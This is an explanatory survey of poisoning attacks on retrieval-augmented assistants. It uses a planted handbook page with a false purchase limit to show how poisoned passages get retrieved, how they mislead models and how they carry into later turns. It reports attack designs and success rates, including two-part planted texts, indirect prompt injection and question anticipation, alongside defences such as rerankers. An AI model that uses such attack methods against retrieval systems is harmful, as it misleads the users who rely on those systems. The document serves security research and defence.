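# Poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented assistants and their effect on the rest of a conversation

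## How an assistant builds its context from documents and earlier turns

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages fetched from a document store before it answers a question. Without these passages, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge ends at a cutoff date and rarely includes a company's internal rules, and a model asked about something outside it may make up a plausible answer. A document store, or knowledge base, lets the operator supply current or private material without retraining the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of attacks on RAG systems, lists Bing Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the products that work this way.

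Anyone who can write to an assistant's knowledge base can influence its answers. A poisoned document is one that an attacker has added or altered there to change the assistant's output. Researchers have mostly studied such documents one question at a time, but people tend to use assistants in conversation, where the model usually rereads its earlier answers before giving the next one.

Suppose a company's handbook requires a second signature for any purchase above $500, and someone plants a page in the company's document store that gives the limit as $5,000. An employee asks the assistant what the limit is, then whether she can order three laptops at $900 each today, and then for a draft of the order note. The order comes to $2,700, so it needs a second signature under the real rule but not the planted one. Her second and third messages don't mention the limit, so whatever limit the assistant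 assumes must come from a new search or from its earlier answers.

### From a document to an answer

A retrieval system splits each file into chunks before adding it to the knowledge base. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between consecutive chunks. A sentence in the middle of a long file therefore appears in two chunks, and a short planted page fits into one. A neural network called an encoder then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

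When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever compares that vector with those of the chunks. Zou and colleagues write the score of a text T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q is the encoder for questions, f_T is the encoder for texts (the two may be the same), and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The retriever returns the K highest-scoring chunks, the top K. OpenAI illustrates the score with a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% although it shares no word with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%, and yet by simple word overlap it would be the best match of the three candidates. What the score captures is closeness of meaning. Truth does not enter into it, and a page with the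 wrong purchase limit is as close to a question about purchase limits as a page with the right one.

The chosen passages go into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the whole process into one line:

R = LLM(p_sys, q, E_K(q, D))

Here D is the knowledge base, q is the user's question, and E_K(q, D) stands for the K passages that the retriever selects from D for q. The system prompt p_sys contains the operator's standing instructions, LLM is the language model, and R is its response. In the experiments, K is 5, and the system prompt instructs the model to answer from the passages as briefly as possible, without explanation.

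The formula has no separate term for parametric knowledge because that knowledge is inside the model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the response as a product of both that knowledge and the retrieved text. The two can disagree, and so can two retrieved passages. Either case is a knowledge conflict, and the formula does not specify how to resolve it. In the handbook example, the model's training is of little help because general knowledge cannot determine one company's signature rule. If the retriever returns both pages, the model has to respond with both $500 and $5,000 in its context.

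### From one turn to the next

A language model does not retain a conversation between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, another developer guide, describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, so the application has to resend the earlier messages at each new turn. OpenAI's servers can do this for the developer, but the model still processes the earlier text and OpenAI still charges for it. This resent text, called the conversation history, consists of the earlier questions, answers and retained passages.

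Many systems also use the conversation history when they search. A question about ordering three laptops today contains neither "limit" nor "signature", so a retriever given only that question may well miss the purchasing rules. Query rewriting addresses this by using the history to turn a follow-up question into a self-contained search query. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) defines the usual form of this step as a function of the new question and all earlier question-answer pairs, so the assistant's own answers are part of the input to the next search.

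Joining these pieces to the one-turn formula gives four steps for turn t, where q_t is the user's new message and H_t the history at that point:

1. The system forms a search query, s_t = f(q_t, H_t).
2. The retriever fetches passages for it, P_t = E_K(s_t, D).
3. The model answers, a_t = LLM(p_sys, H_t, q_t, P_t).
4. The system updates the history, H_(t+1) = keep(H_t, q_t, P_t, a_t).

At the first turn, H_1 is empty and s_1 is normally just q_1, so the steps reduce to the formula of Zhang and colleagues. From the second turn on, the history can enter through both the search query and the prompt.

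Not every design opens both routes. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations, without any attacker, in which a user revealed a question bit by bit. Compared with asking the full question at once, answers lost 7.1 points of F1 (a score out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer) when the system searched with only the latest message, and 5.1 points when it searched with all the user's messages. Operators thus have a reason unrelated to security to include the conversation history in the search. But neither query includes the assistant's answers, so in such a system a false answer can reach the next one only through the prompt.

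Other designs include more of the conversation history. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system entered in a research competition on multi-turn RAG. The system rewrites the question, retrieves candidate passages, reorders them using the conversation, and gives the model the top five along with the full history.

### What the system keeps

The fourth step, keep, varies most between systems and determines how carry-over can happen. Carry-over is the influence of a poisoned passage on a later turn in which the assistant does not retrieve it again.

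Some systems keep their answers in the conversation but not the passages they retrieved. LlamaIndex's *Condense plus context*, a chat component in a widely used open-source toolkit, condenses the conversation into a standalone question, retrieves passages, and produces an answer. It then saves the user's message and the text of the answer to memory. It returns the passages to the application as a list of sources but doesn't keep them in the conversation. In the handbook case, the planted page would be gone by the second turn, but the $5,000 figure would remain in the assistant's own words. Whether the answer still names its source depends on the prompt. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), another competition entry, instructs its model not to mention the documents or cite source numbers, and to answer as if it already knew the information, so the answer gives a later turn no hint of which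 page to check.

Other systems keep the raw passages. OpenAI's conversation objects store messages, tool calls and tool outputs. If the search runs as a tool, its results are a tool output, so the planted page stays in the model's context at every later turn, whether or not a new search finds it. The genuine handbook page also stays if the first search returned it.

A model accepts a limited amount of text at once, so a long conversation eventually requires choosing what to keep. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that clears old tool results once the prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default. It keeps the three most recent results and replaces each older one with a placeholder. The assistant's answers remain, so as the conversation grows, more of them appear without the retrieved passages they were based on.

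Under a second option, compaction, the model writes a summary of the conversation and the software replaces the entire history with it. In Anthropic's example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. The default instructions list important discoveries, constraints and decisions as things to include in the summary, and the model could easily treat a purchase limit as any of these. Anthropic advises against compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

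A method that needs less computation is to keep only a window of recent turns. *RAG-DIVE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate such dialogues, compared a complete history with no history, the first question alone, and the last three turns. The three-turn window showed no loss of quality. The query rewriter in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* also uses the last three pairs of question and answer. A false answer drops out of such a window after three more turns, unless a later answer repeats it.

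Earlier turns may affect even a model that receives no conversation history. In *CMT-RAG* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the answering model receives only the current sub-question and its evidence, but the surrounding software stores earlier sub-questions with their answers and the identifiers of their paragraphs. When a new question refers back to an earlier one, the software writes the stored answer into the new sub-question and can fetch the old paragraphs again. Zhou and colleagues did not test poisoned documents, but the design suggests that a false answer could return as part of a later question. Some assistants also have stored memory, which consists of notes saved in one conversation and read in later ones. Anthropic implements it as files that persist between sessions.

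### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker considered here can write to a source that feeds the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues give as examples people who edit Wikipedia pages, publish fake news or run malicious websites, and insiders with access to a company's private documents. For Wikipedia, they cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents. The attacker cannot change the model, the retriever or the user's questions. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a paper on defences, assumes that the attacker cannot change the system prompt either, and typically allows one to five planted documents when the retriever returns ten.

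In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the attack replaces the knowledge base D with D_poison, which is D plus a set of poisoned texts, and changes nothing else in the formula. Some experiments let the attacker read the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a publicly available retriever, while others give the attacker no access to the retriever. The attacker cannot alter the retriever in either case.

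Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that in 42 of the 64 attack papers they collected, the attack begins by poisoning the knowledge base, before any retrieval.

The same limits on the attacker apply at every turn of a conversation, and the attacker has no access to the history. If H_t contains a false purchase limit, the retriever fetched the planted page and the system kept either the page or something the assistant wrote after reading it. The attacker had to expect a question about the purchase limit, but did not have to foresee the rest of the conversation, including the part about laptops.

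A planted text can influence an assistant through a false claim or an instruction. The $5,000 page makes a false claim. It is written for staff, like any other handbook page, and only the figure is wrong. *ToxicRAG* (2026) calls this kind of content declarative misinformation and distinguishes it from prompt injection. An instruction is written for the assistant and might tell it to give a certain answer whenever someone asks about purchases. Instructions hidden in material the model reads, rather than typed by the user, are called indirect prompt injection.

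The difference between misleading content and an explicit command can be small, as two attacks tested by Zhang and colleagues show. Both use a text in which one part gets it retrieved and another part acts on the model. That second part is misleading content in one attack and a command in the other. The difference matters more to a defender. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors reliably caught injected instructions. Such a detector would miss the $5,000 page, because the page contains no injected instruction and recognising its error requires knowing the real limit.

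### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test questions on which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. If w_i is the wanted answer to question q_i and there are N test questions, then

ASR = (1/N) × the number of i for which LLM(p_sys, q_i, E_K(q_i, D_poison)) = w_i

Accuracy is the share of the same questions that the system answers correctly. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o-mini judges whether a response matches the answer the attacker wanted or the correct one. They used 100 questions for each type of attack and left out any that the system already answered in the attacker's favour without poisoned documents, so that chance agreement would not inflate the result.

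Accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) need not add up to 100%. On a set of real Google searches, with a knowledge base of about 2.7 million texts, accuracy was 82% before the attack. One attack that planted false claims lowered accuracy to 27% and had an ASR of 62%. The remaining 11% of responses were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted, so reporting only the ASR would leave out that part of the damage.

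Zhang and colleagues also ran a multi-turn test. They split each target question into natural sub-questions, rewrote every query using the full conversation history, and scored the answer at the final turn. An attack could succeed in this test because the last search fetched a poisoned passage, or because the model relied on a false answer from an earlier turn. Only the second is carry-over. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to record which passages the system retrieved at each turn, or keep the poisoned ones out of the later searches.

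## How a planted document comes to be retrieved

Before the planted handbook page can mislead the employee who asks about the purchase limit, the retriever has to place it in the top K for her question. The language model then has to read it and answer $5,000. Zou and colleagues call these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a planted text P, a target question Q and a wanted answer R, they are:

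- Retrieval condition: P is in E_K(Q, D_poison), the K passages that the retriever selects from the poisoned knowledge base.
- Generation condition: the model answers Q with R when P is the only passage it receives.

The generation condition is a simplification because it considers the planted text alone, while a real prompt usually holds several passages. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that can mislead the model on its own is more likely to do so alongside others. The text can still fail to mislead the model if another passage in the prompt contradicts it.

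### Matching the question and misleading the model

The two conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question is extremely close to it but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack therefore uses the two-part texts described earlier, with one part to match the question and another to support the false answer.

They tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with five planted texts per question and K = 5. Texts with only the matching part took all five places in the prompt, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 3%. Texts with only the misleading part took 48% of the places, and the ASR was 69%. With both parts, planted texts took 96% of the places, and the ASR was 97%.

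On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the misleading part alone filled 99% of the places, and the attack success rate was 100%. A false passage that stays on topic, such as the $5,000 page, may therefore be retrieved without a special matching part.

The study's main result, from 2024, was an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% with five planted texts per question in knowledge bases of millions of texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the ASR was between 91% and 99% on three datasets, the largest of which had 8.8 million texts. It was still 95% for the Natural Questions targets when the knowledge base held 21 million Wikipedia passages. A larger knowledge base gives little protection because a planted text competes only with the texts closest to the question, and a larger collection need not contain more of those.

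These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and the scoring was generous, since a response counted as a success if it contained the attacker's answer anywhere, even if the model then rejected it. When the researchers judged GPT-4's responses by hand, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

### Results under a common test

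In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues released RAG Security Bench, which compares attacks under the same conditions and is the source of the figures in the previous section. Of its 13 attacks, seven are designed to produce a specific wrong answer and six to make the assistant refuse to answer. Three of those six target only questions that contain a chosen phrase. The 15 datasets are five established question sets and two enlarged versions of each. By default, GPT-4o-mini answers from the top five retrieved passages.

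The black-box form of PoisonedRAG, a false-claim attack in which the attacker has no access to the retriever, had an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions and 65% to 91% on the other four original datasets.

The 62% is so far below the original 97% because the generation part was weak. Retrieval still worked, with planted texts again filling 96% of the places. GPT-4o-mini wrote the false passages as well as answering the questions, and it often failed to produce a passage that worked. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, with GPT-4o-mini still answering, the ASR rose to 84%. Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the writer partly to save money, estimating that this attack would cost about $10 per dataset with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1. The difference would be tiny for an attacker interested in a single question, so 62% may understate the risk.

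### How true documents protect

The enlarged datasets add either 5 or 30 texts with the correct answer for each target question. The table below shows how this changed the results of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The last column is for CorruptRAG-AK, an attack that tries to make each planted text effective on its own.

| True texts added per question | Places filled by PoisonedRAG texts | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | ASR of PoisonedRAG | ASR of CorruptRAG-AK |
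|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| 5 | 48% | 65% | 11% | 50% |
| 30 | 19% | 89% | 3% | 20% |

Adding true texts protects the assistant partly because they take places in the prompt that planted texts could otherwise fill. The prompt holds only five retrieved passages, and with 30 true texts added, only about one of the five was planted.

An earlier experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that displacement alone would not explain so large a fall. They fixed the number of planted texts among the five retrieved passages and filled the other places with ordinary ones. On Natural Questions, the ASR was 48% with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. In the benchmark with five true texts added, prompts contained between two and three planted texts on average, but the ASR was only 11%.

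The studies used different language models and different false passages, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. The other retrieved passages also differed. In the original Natural Questions data, the top five passages for most questions included only one that supported the correct answer, so a planted text appeared mostly alongside passages that did not answer the question. In the enlarged versions, several passages state the correct answer, which gives the model evidence against the planted one.

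The benchmark probably overstates how much protection ordinary redundancy gives. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the true texts for the target questions and put the question at the start of each text, which raised the texts' similarity scores. An operator does not know in advance which questions an attacker will target, and genuine documents rarely repeat a user's question. Even with 30 true texts added, CorruptRAG-AK had an attack success rate of 20%, and 44% in the corresponding test on MS-MARCO, a set of questions from Bing searches.

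Many web pages repeat a well-known fact, but a private knowledge base may state a company's signature rule only once, since extra copies can go out of date. If the handbook has one page on purchase limits and the attacker adds another, the rest of the top five results might be pages on travel or expenses, which contradict neither figure. The attacker could also plant several pages that all give the false $5,000 limit, so that it has more support in the prompt than the real one.

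Keeping a second copy of the knowledge base helps somewhat. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings and used regression to estimate each setting's effect. Adding a clean duplicate database lowered the ASR by 4.4 percentage points and raised the rate of correct answers by 6 points. If the attacker poisoned the duplicate as well, the ASR rose by 6.2 points, which more than cancelled the reduction. A backup that automatically copies every new document would therefore not provide this protection.

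### The number of passages and the way of scoring them

Raising K, the number of passages retrieved, makes room for more planted texts but also for more true ones. Pereira and colleagues found that going from two passages to five raised the chance of retrieving at least one planted text by 9.2 percentage points. The effect on the attack success rate was too small to rank among the five strongest effects, and it varied with the dataset and the retriever.

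On the original Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues varied K, the number of retrieved passages, from 5 to 30. Most attacks stayed effective because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. On the enlarged versions, a higher K brought in more planted texts but generally did not raise the attack success rate, since the prompt also contained plenty of correct answers. A larger K can still reduce the damage if the attacker has planted only a few texts. With five planted texts, Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 41% on HotpotQA at K = 50, compared with 99% at K = 5. However, 41% is still high for an attacker who controls about a tenth of the retrieved passages, and the longer prompt takes more computation to process.

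In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, the type of retriever had a larger effect. Their baseline was BM25, which scores a text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A retriever that compares vectors lowered the chance of retrieving a planted text by 4 percentage points and the attack success rate (ASR) by 7.3. One that follows links between related documents lowered them by 17 and 14.3 points. The planted passages deliberately repeated the question's key terms, which makes BM25 more likely to retrieve them, so another attack might reverse the order. The choice of language model affected the ASR more than the retriever did.

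Systems that compare vectors also differ in how they measure closeness. For a question vector u and a text vector v, the dot product is

u · v = |u| |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the vectors, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. Cosine similarity uses only cos θ. Under the dot product, a text can therefore score higher simply because its vector is longer, which gives an attacker who can study the retriever something more to exploit.

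Phantom is an attack that tries to make the assistant refuse questions containing a chosen phrase. Zhang and colleagues found that its attack success rate on Natural Questions was 97% when the retriever used the dot product and 0% when it used cosine similarity. For black-box PoisonedRAG, the rates were 63% and 61%. Switching to cosine similarity therefore stops some attacks that depend on how the retriever calculates similarity, but does little against a text that is close to the question in meaning.

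### Chunking

Attack studies often insert short texts directly into the knowledge base, without splitting them into chunks as a real system would. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that this makes earlier attacks look stronger than they are. If a planted passage sits inside a longer document, a chunk boundary may cut it in two. One chunk might then match the question but lack the false answer, while the next contains the false answer but matches the question poorly.

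Pereira and colleagues, by contrast, found that chunking made little difference. They compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, with overlaps of 64 and 100. The results are compatible, because each of their planted documents was a single paragraph and probably fitted into one chunk.

A planted passage no longer than the overlap between chunks always appears whole in at least one chunk. OpenAI's default overlap is more than long enough for a passage stating a false purchase limit. The surrounding text could still lower the chunk's similarity score, since the vector represents the whole chunk.

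An attacker can also prepare for chunking. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted texts that remain effective when the attacker doesn't know the chunk boundaries and the question's wording changes. They report that under these more realistic conditions, its texts were up to 1.68 times as effective at producing false answers as those of earlier attacks.

### Reranking

Many systems add a second selection step. The retriever fetches a larger set of candidates, and another model, the reranker, chooses which of them go into the prompt. A retriever usually encodes the question and the text separately, but a reranker reads them together. This takes more computation, so it is practical only for a short list.

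Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B as the answering model. They had trained both on ordinary documents, without any examples of attacks. The ASR of four attacks changed as follows:

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
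| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| False passage without a matching part | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

CorruptRAG-AS is a simpler variant of CorruptRAG-AK. Before reranking, Yang and colleagues appended the target question to every candidate, so that planted texts already containing it lost their advantage. The figures therefore reflect both the reranker and this extra step, and a system with only a reranker might perform worse.

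The last row of the table is the most relevant to the handbook example. Without a reranker, adding the matching part raised the ASR of a false passage from 37% to 72.6%. With a reranker, most of that advantage disappeared, but the false passage alone was almost as effective as before. A reranker scores passages by how well they answer the question, and a clear statement that the limit is $5,000 answers it very well. Yang and colleagues also designed planted texts to rank well with rerankers, and they report strong results even with a single planted document.

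### Knowing the question in advance

Most attacks require some knowledge of what users will ask. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the assumptions behind 12 earlier attacks. Six needed the exact question, and five needed its topic or a set of typical questions. The last did not need the question, but needed access to the retriever and the knowledge base.

Exact wording matters more for some attacks and tests than for others. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the attack success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, slight rephrasing could halve an attack's effectiveness.

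A planted text seldom affects questions on other subjects. Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. Black-box planted texts appeared among the retrieved passages for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. An operator who tests the assistant on a random sample of questions will therefore probably see nothing wrong, which makes the attack hard to notice.

MIRAGE is an attempt to remove that limit. The attacker starts from a genuine document, simulates the questions that different kinds of users might ask about it, and writes one false document to cover them. The attacker doesn't know the users' real questions or the system's retriever, language model or other documents, and uses substitute models to refine the text. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on real questions that had not been used to prepare it. They used three collections of long documents,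 including a biomedical and a financial one, with three retrievers and three language models, and report that MIRAGE outperformed earlier attacks. An attacker may therefore need to anticipate only the subject of a question and the various ways people ask about it.

### Why the opening question is the easier target

An opening question is probably easier to anticipate than a later one. This is an inference from the results on wording and subject, because none of these experiments compared attacks on the two.

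An opening question has to make sense without earlier conversation, and many users are likely to start with similar questions. Anyone who knows that a company has purchasing rules can guess that staff will ask about the limit. Later questions depend more on the user's circumstances and the assistant's previous answers. Few attackers would foresee the laptop question, and a page written for it would be useless for most other conversations. In the benchmark's multi-turn test, the retriever found fewer planted texts at the final turn, which is consistent with this explanation, but the test did not compare questions by how predictable they were.

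There are exceptions. Someone may open with a very specific problem, and some follow-up questions are routine, such as whom to ask for approval. Query rewriting can also turn the laptop question into a search for the purchase limit, which the planted page again closely matches. Otherwise the assistant may retrieve the page only once, to answer the employee's first question.

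## Why models treat retrieved text as true

Once the planted handbook page is in the prompt, the language model could question or ignore it, but in most experiments models repeat what such a page states. This is partly because RAG is meant to let documents correct what a model learned in training. Prompts usually tell the model to answer from the passages, and some training and decoding methods favor answers that stick to them. If the page states a private fact, such as a purchase limit, the model also has no knowledge of its own to check it against. Researchers have tested the effects of prompts and decoding methods directly, but how far ordinary training makes commercial models trust documents is mostly conjecture.

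### Replacing outdated knowledge

A model may give an outdated answer even when it has also learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open-weight models gave the outdated answer although a test could bring out the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases. A retrieved document can supply the same kind of correction.

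If the company raised its purchase limit last week, the assistant should give the new figure. It couldn't do this if it rejected every page that contradicted its training. But being open to such updates also makes the assistant more likely to accept the planted page, because a false change looks just like a real one in the prompt.

In May 2024, Google's AI search answers recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day (Pham and Tran, 2026, *Don't Pick a Winner*). Both answers faithfully repeated retrieved pages, the first a forum joke and the second a satirical article.

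### A conflict as a weighing of two signals

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe a knowledge conflict as a weighing of two scores. For a question q and a possible answer y, s_param(y | q) is the score that the model gives y without documents, and s_ctx(y | q, D_r) is its score with the retrieved passages D_r. The model's choice is then the answer y with the highest value of

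λ(q) s_param(y | q) + (1 − λ(q)) s_ctx(y | q, D_r)

The implicit trust weight λ(q) is the weight, between 0 and 1, on the model's memory, so the retrieved passages dominate when it is low. According to earlier work that Mohsin and colleagues review, models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the context when they are uncertain. The wording of the prompt also affects this balance.

Suppose the model's memory puts the true answer 4 points ahead of the false one, while the passages put the false answer 6 points ahead. If λ is the weight on memory and 1 − λ the weight on the passages, the true answer wins when 4λ > 6(1 − λ), or λ > 0.6. For one company's purchase limit, memory gives neither figure more than a tiny lead, so the passages determine the answer at almost any λ.

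The formula is an abstraction, because nobody has found a number λ stored in a model, and s_ctx already reflects some parametric knowledge since the same network computes it. But the formula helps separate the causes of a model's answer. An instruction may change λ, a more convincing document raises the false answer's s_ctx, and a model has little parametric knowledge about an obscure subject.

### What the prompt changes

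Early experiments on knowledge conflicts seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) begins with two of them. In a 2021 study that swapped names in existing passages, models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluently written counter-evidence, they followed the passage about 96% of the time. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also attributes the earlier result to crude substitutions. A passage with one swapped name may still contain details that fit only the original name, but an attacker can write a passage whose details all fit the false claim.

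Jeripity Venkata distinguishes three situations, or regimes. The model may see only a document and a question, may have already given its own answer before the document appears, or may have instructions that specify which source to use. To compare them, Jeripity Venkata paired each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, with a document consisting of one confident false sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

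| Model | Document and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer to essentially every question in that subset.

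Jeripity Venkata concludes that the instruction is the most powerful variable in the study. That conclusion seems to need qualifying, because the first column shows that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time without any instruction, so telling them to rely on the document could add very little. The experiment shows that an instruction can largely remove their trust in the document, but something else must have created that trust. The instruction to use their own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors, and this warning may account for part of the effect.

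An operator could hardly give that instruction to a handbook assistant, whose purpose is to answer from the handbook. Jeripity Venkata suggests a milder instruction, to check claims from unverified sources against the model's own knowledge, but has not tested it against deliberate attacks. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* found that prompts asking small models to abstain did not work when the context was misleading.

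### Well-known facts and unknown ones

The three-regimes study also sorted its questions by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's false one for 95.3% of questions in the least-viewed third and 71.7% in the most-viewed third. Llama's rates were 84.6% and 53.8%. Across the five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31–40%. This fits the idea that a model gives its own answer more weight when the subject is more familiar, although Gemini's rate hardly changed between the thirds.

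When the models saw only the document and the question, a subject's fame did much less to prevent false answers. Claude still gave the false answer for 98.7% of the most-viewed third of subjects, and only Llama avoided it noticeably more often when the subject was famous. Knowing a fact seems to help mainly when something elicits the model's own answer first. In the handbook conversation, the planted page arrives with the employee's first question, before the assistant has answered anything.

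Following the document was not always a mistake, because the models answered only between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly without one. In the version of the test where the prompt merely told the model its earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups.

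None of these questions concerned private facts, so the claim that a model is especially easy to mislead about a purchase limit is an inference, though a fairly safe one, from results on obscure public facts. Earlier studies cited by Jeripity Venkata found that when retrieved passages disagree, models prefer the one that matches their parametric knowledge, meaning what they learned in training. A model has no such knowledge of a private purchase limit to help it choose between a page that lists $500 and one that lists $5,000.

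### What training and decoding change

Some methods deliberately train a model to follow its context. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) cites Context-DPO, which teaches a model to prefer answers that are faithful to the supplied text. Commercial developers rarely publish enough detail to show how much of their training has this effect. Jeripity Venkata proposes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, makes commercial models defer to documents by default but stop when told to. Mohsin and colleagues argue that training rewards a model for using everything in its context and gives it no built-in way to discount misinformation. Testing either idea would require comparing models that differ only in the relevant part of their training, which neither study did.

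Decoding, the step that turns a model's scores into words, is easier to test because researchers can change it without changing the model. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model with and without the context and exaggerates the difference:

score = (1 + α) s_ctx − α s_param

In the earlier formula, this amounts to a trust weight of −α, so a high score from memory counts against an answer. A variant called AdaCAD automatically sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's two predictions, which measures how much they differ. AdaCAD therefore favours the document most strongly when document and memory disagree most.

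Pham and Tran tested these methods with GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. Each question comes with a small set of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, in four versions:

- right: the original facts;
- missing: one fact needed for the answer is absent;
- wrong: false facts replace the ones that lead to the answer;
- both: the true and the false facts appear together.

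Because the model and its knowledge stay the same, any difference in results between versions must come from the context. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

Pham and Tran ran 13 methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen, no method did well with both right and wrong context. Methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Astute RAG and GenRead, which put memory first, scored only 40 and 1 with the right context, and −8 and −2 with the wrong context.

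The effect of decoding was clearest on 267 cases in which Llama could answer correctly by itself but received the wrong context. Llama gave wrong answers in 19.9% of these cases with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. The share of correct answers stayed at 11–13%, so amplifying the context's influence had turned abstentions into false answers. When the context was right, AdaCAD scored highest of any method, at 66.8 compared with 55.7 for ordinary decoding.

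AdaCAD's weakness is that a disagreement between the model and the retrieved text does not show which is wrong. When the retrieved text was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if Llama's own answer was correct and 0.367 if it was not, a difference well within the margin of error.

GRACE also suggests that a model that repeats a false context often still has the correct knowledge available. When given the wrong context, Qwen correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer alone, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. Pham and Tran then built a system in which the model first writes down what it knows about each supplied fact, and other components weigh these notes against the context. This system raised the figure to 67.0% for Qwen, and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. The false facts in GRACE are database entries rather than persuasive pages, so the results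 may not apply directly to a planted document.

### An internal direction

Another group looked for the choice between memory and context inside the model. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, collected questions that a model answered correctly by itself but incorrectly after reading a false passage. They recorded the model's activations h, the numbers that represent the text at a given layer, at the last token of each prompt. They then averaged the activations for prompts with and without the passage and took the difference:

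v = mean(h without the passage) − mean(h with the passage)

They replaced h with h + αv while the model processed a new question with a false passage. A positive α should push the answer towards what the model learned in training, and a negative α towards the passage.

The effect appeared in all four models tested, which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. On a version of Natural Questions with swapped answers, the positive push raised the share of answers that matched the model's memory from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen3-8B the gain was only 8 points. Directions computed from randomly split data had almost no effect.

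Lou and colleagues intervened in the model, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation that a single direction can shift which source the model relies on, at least in small models. The direction concerns the source of an answer rather than its truth, and the result does not explain how training produced it. They also report that using this direction to strengthen reliance on the prompt improved performance on ordinary RAG tasks. The same change would presumably also give planted documents more influence over the model's answers.

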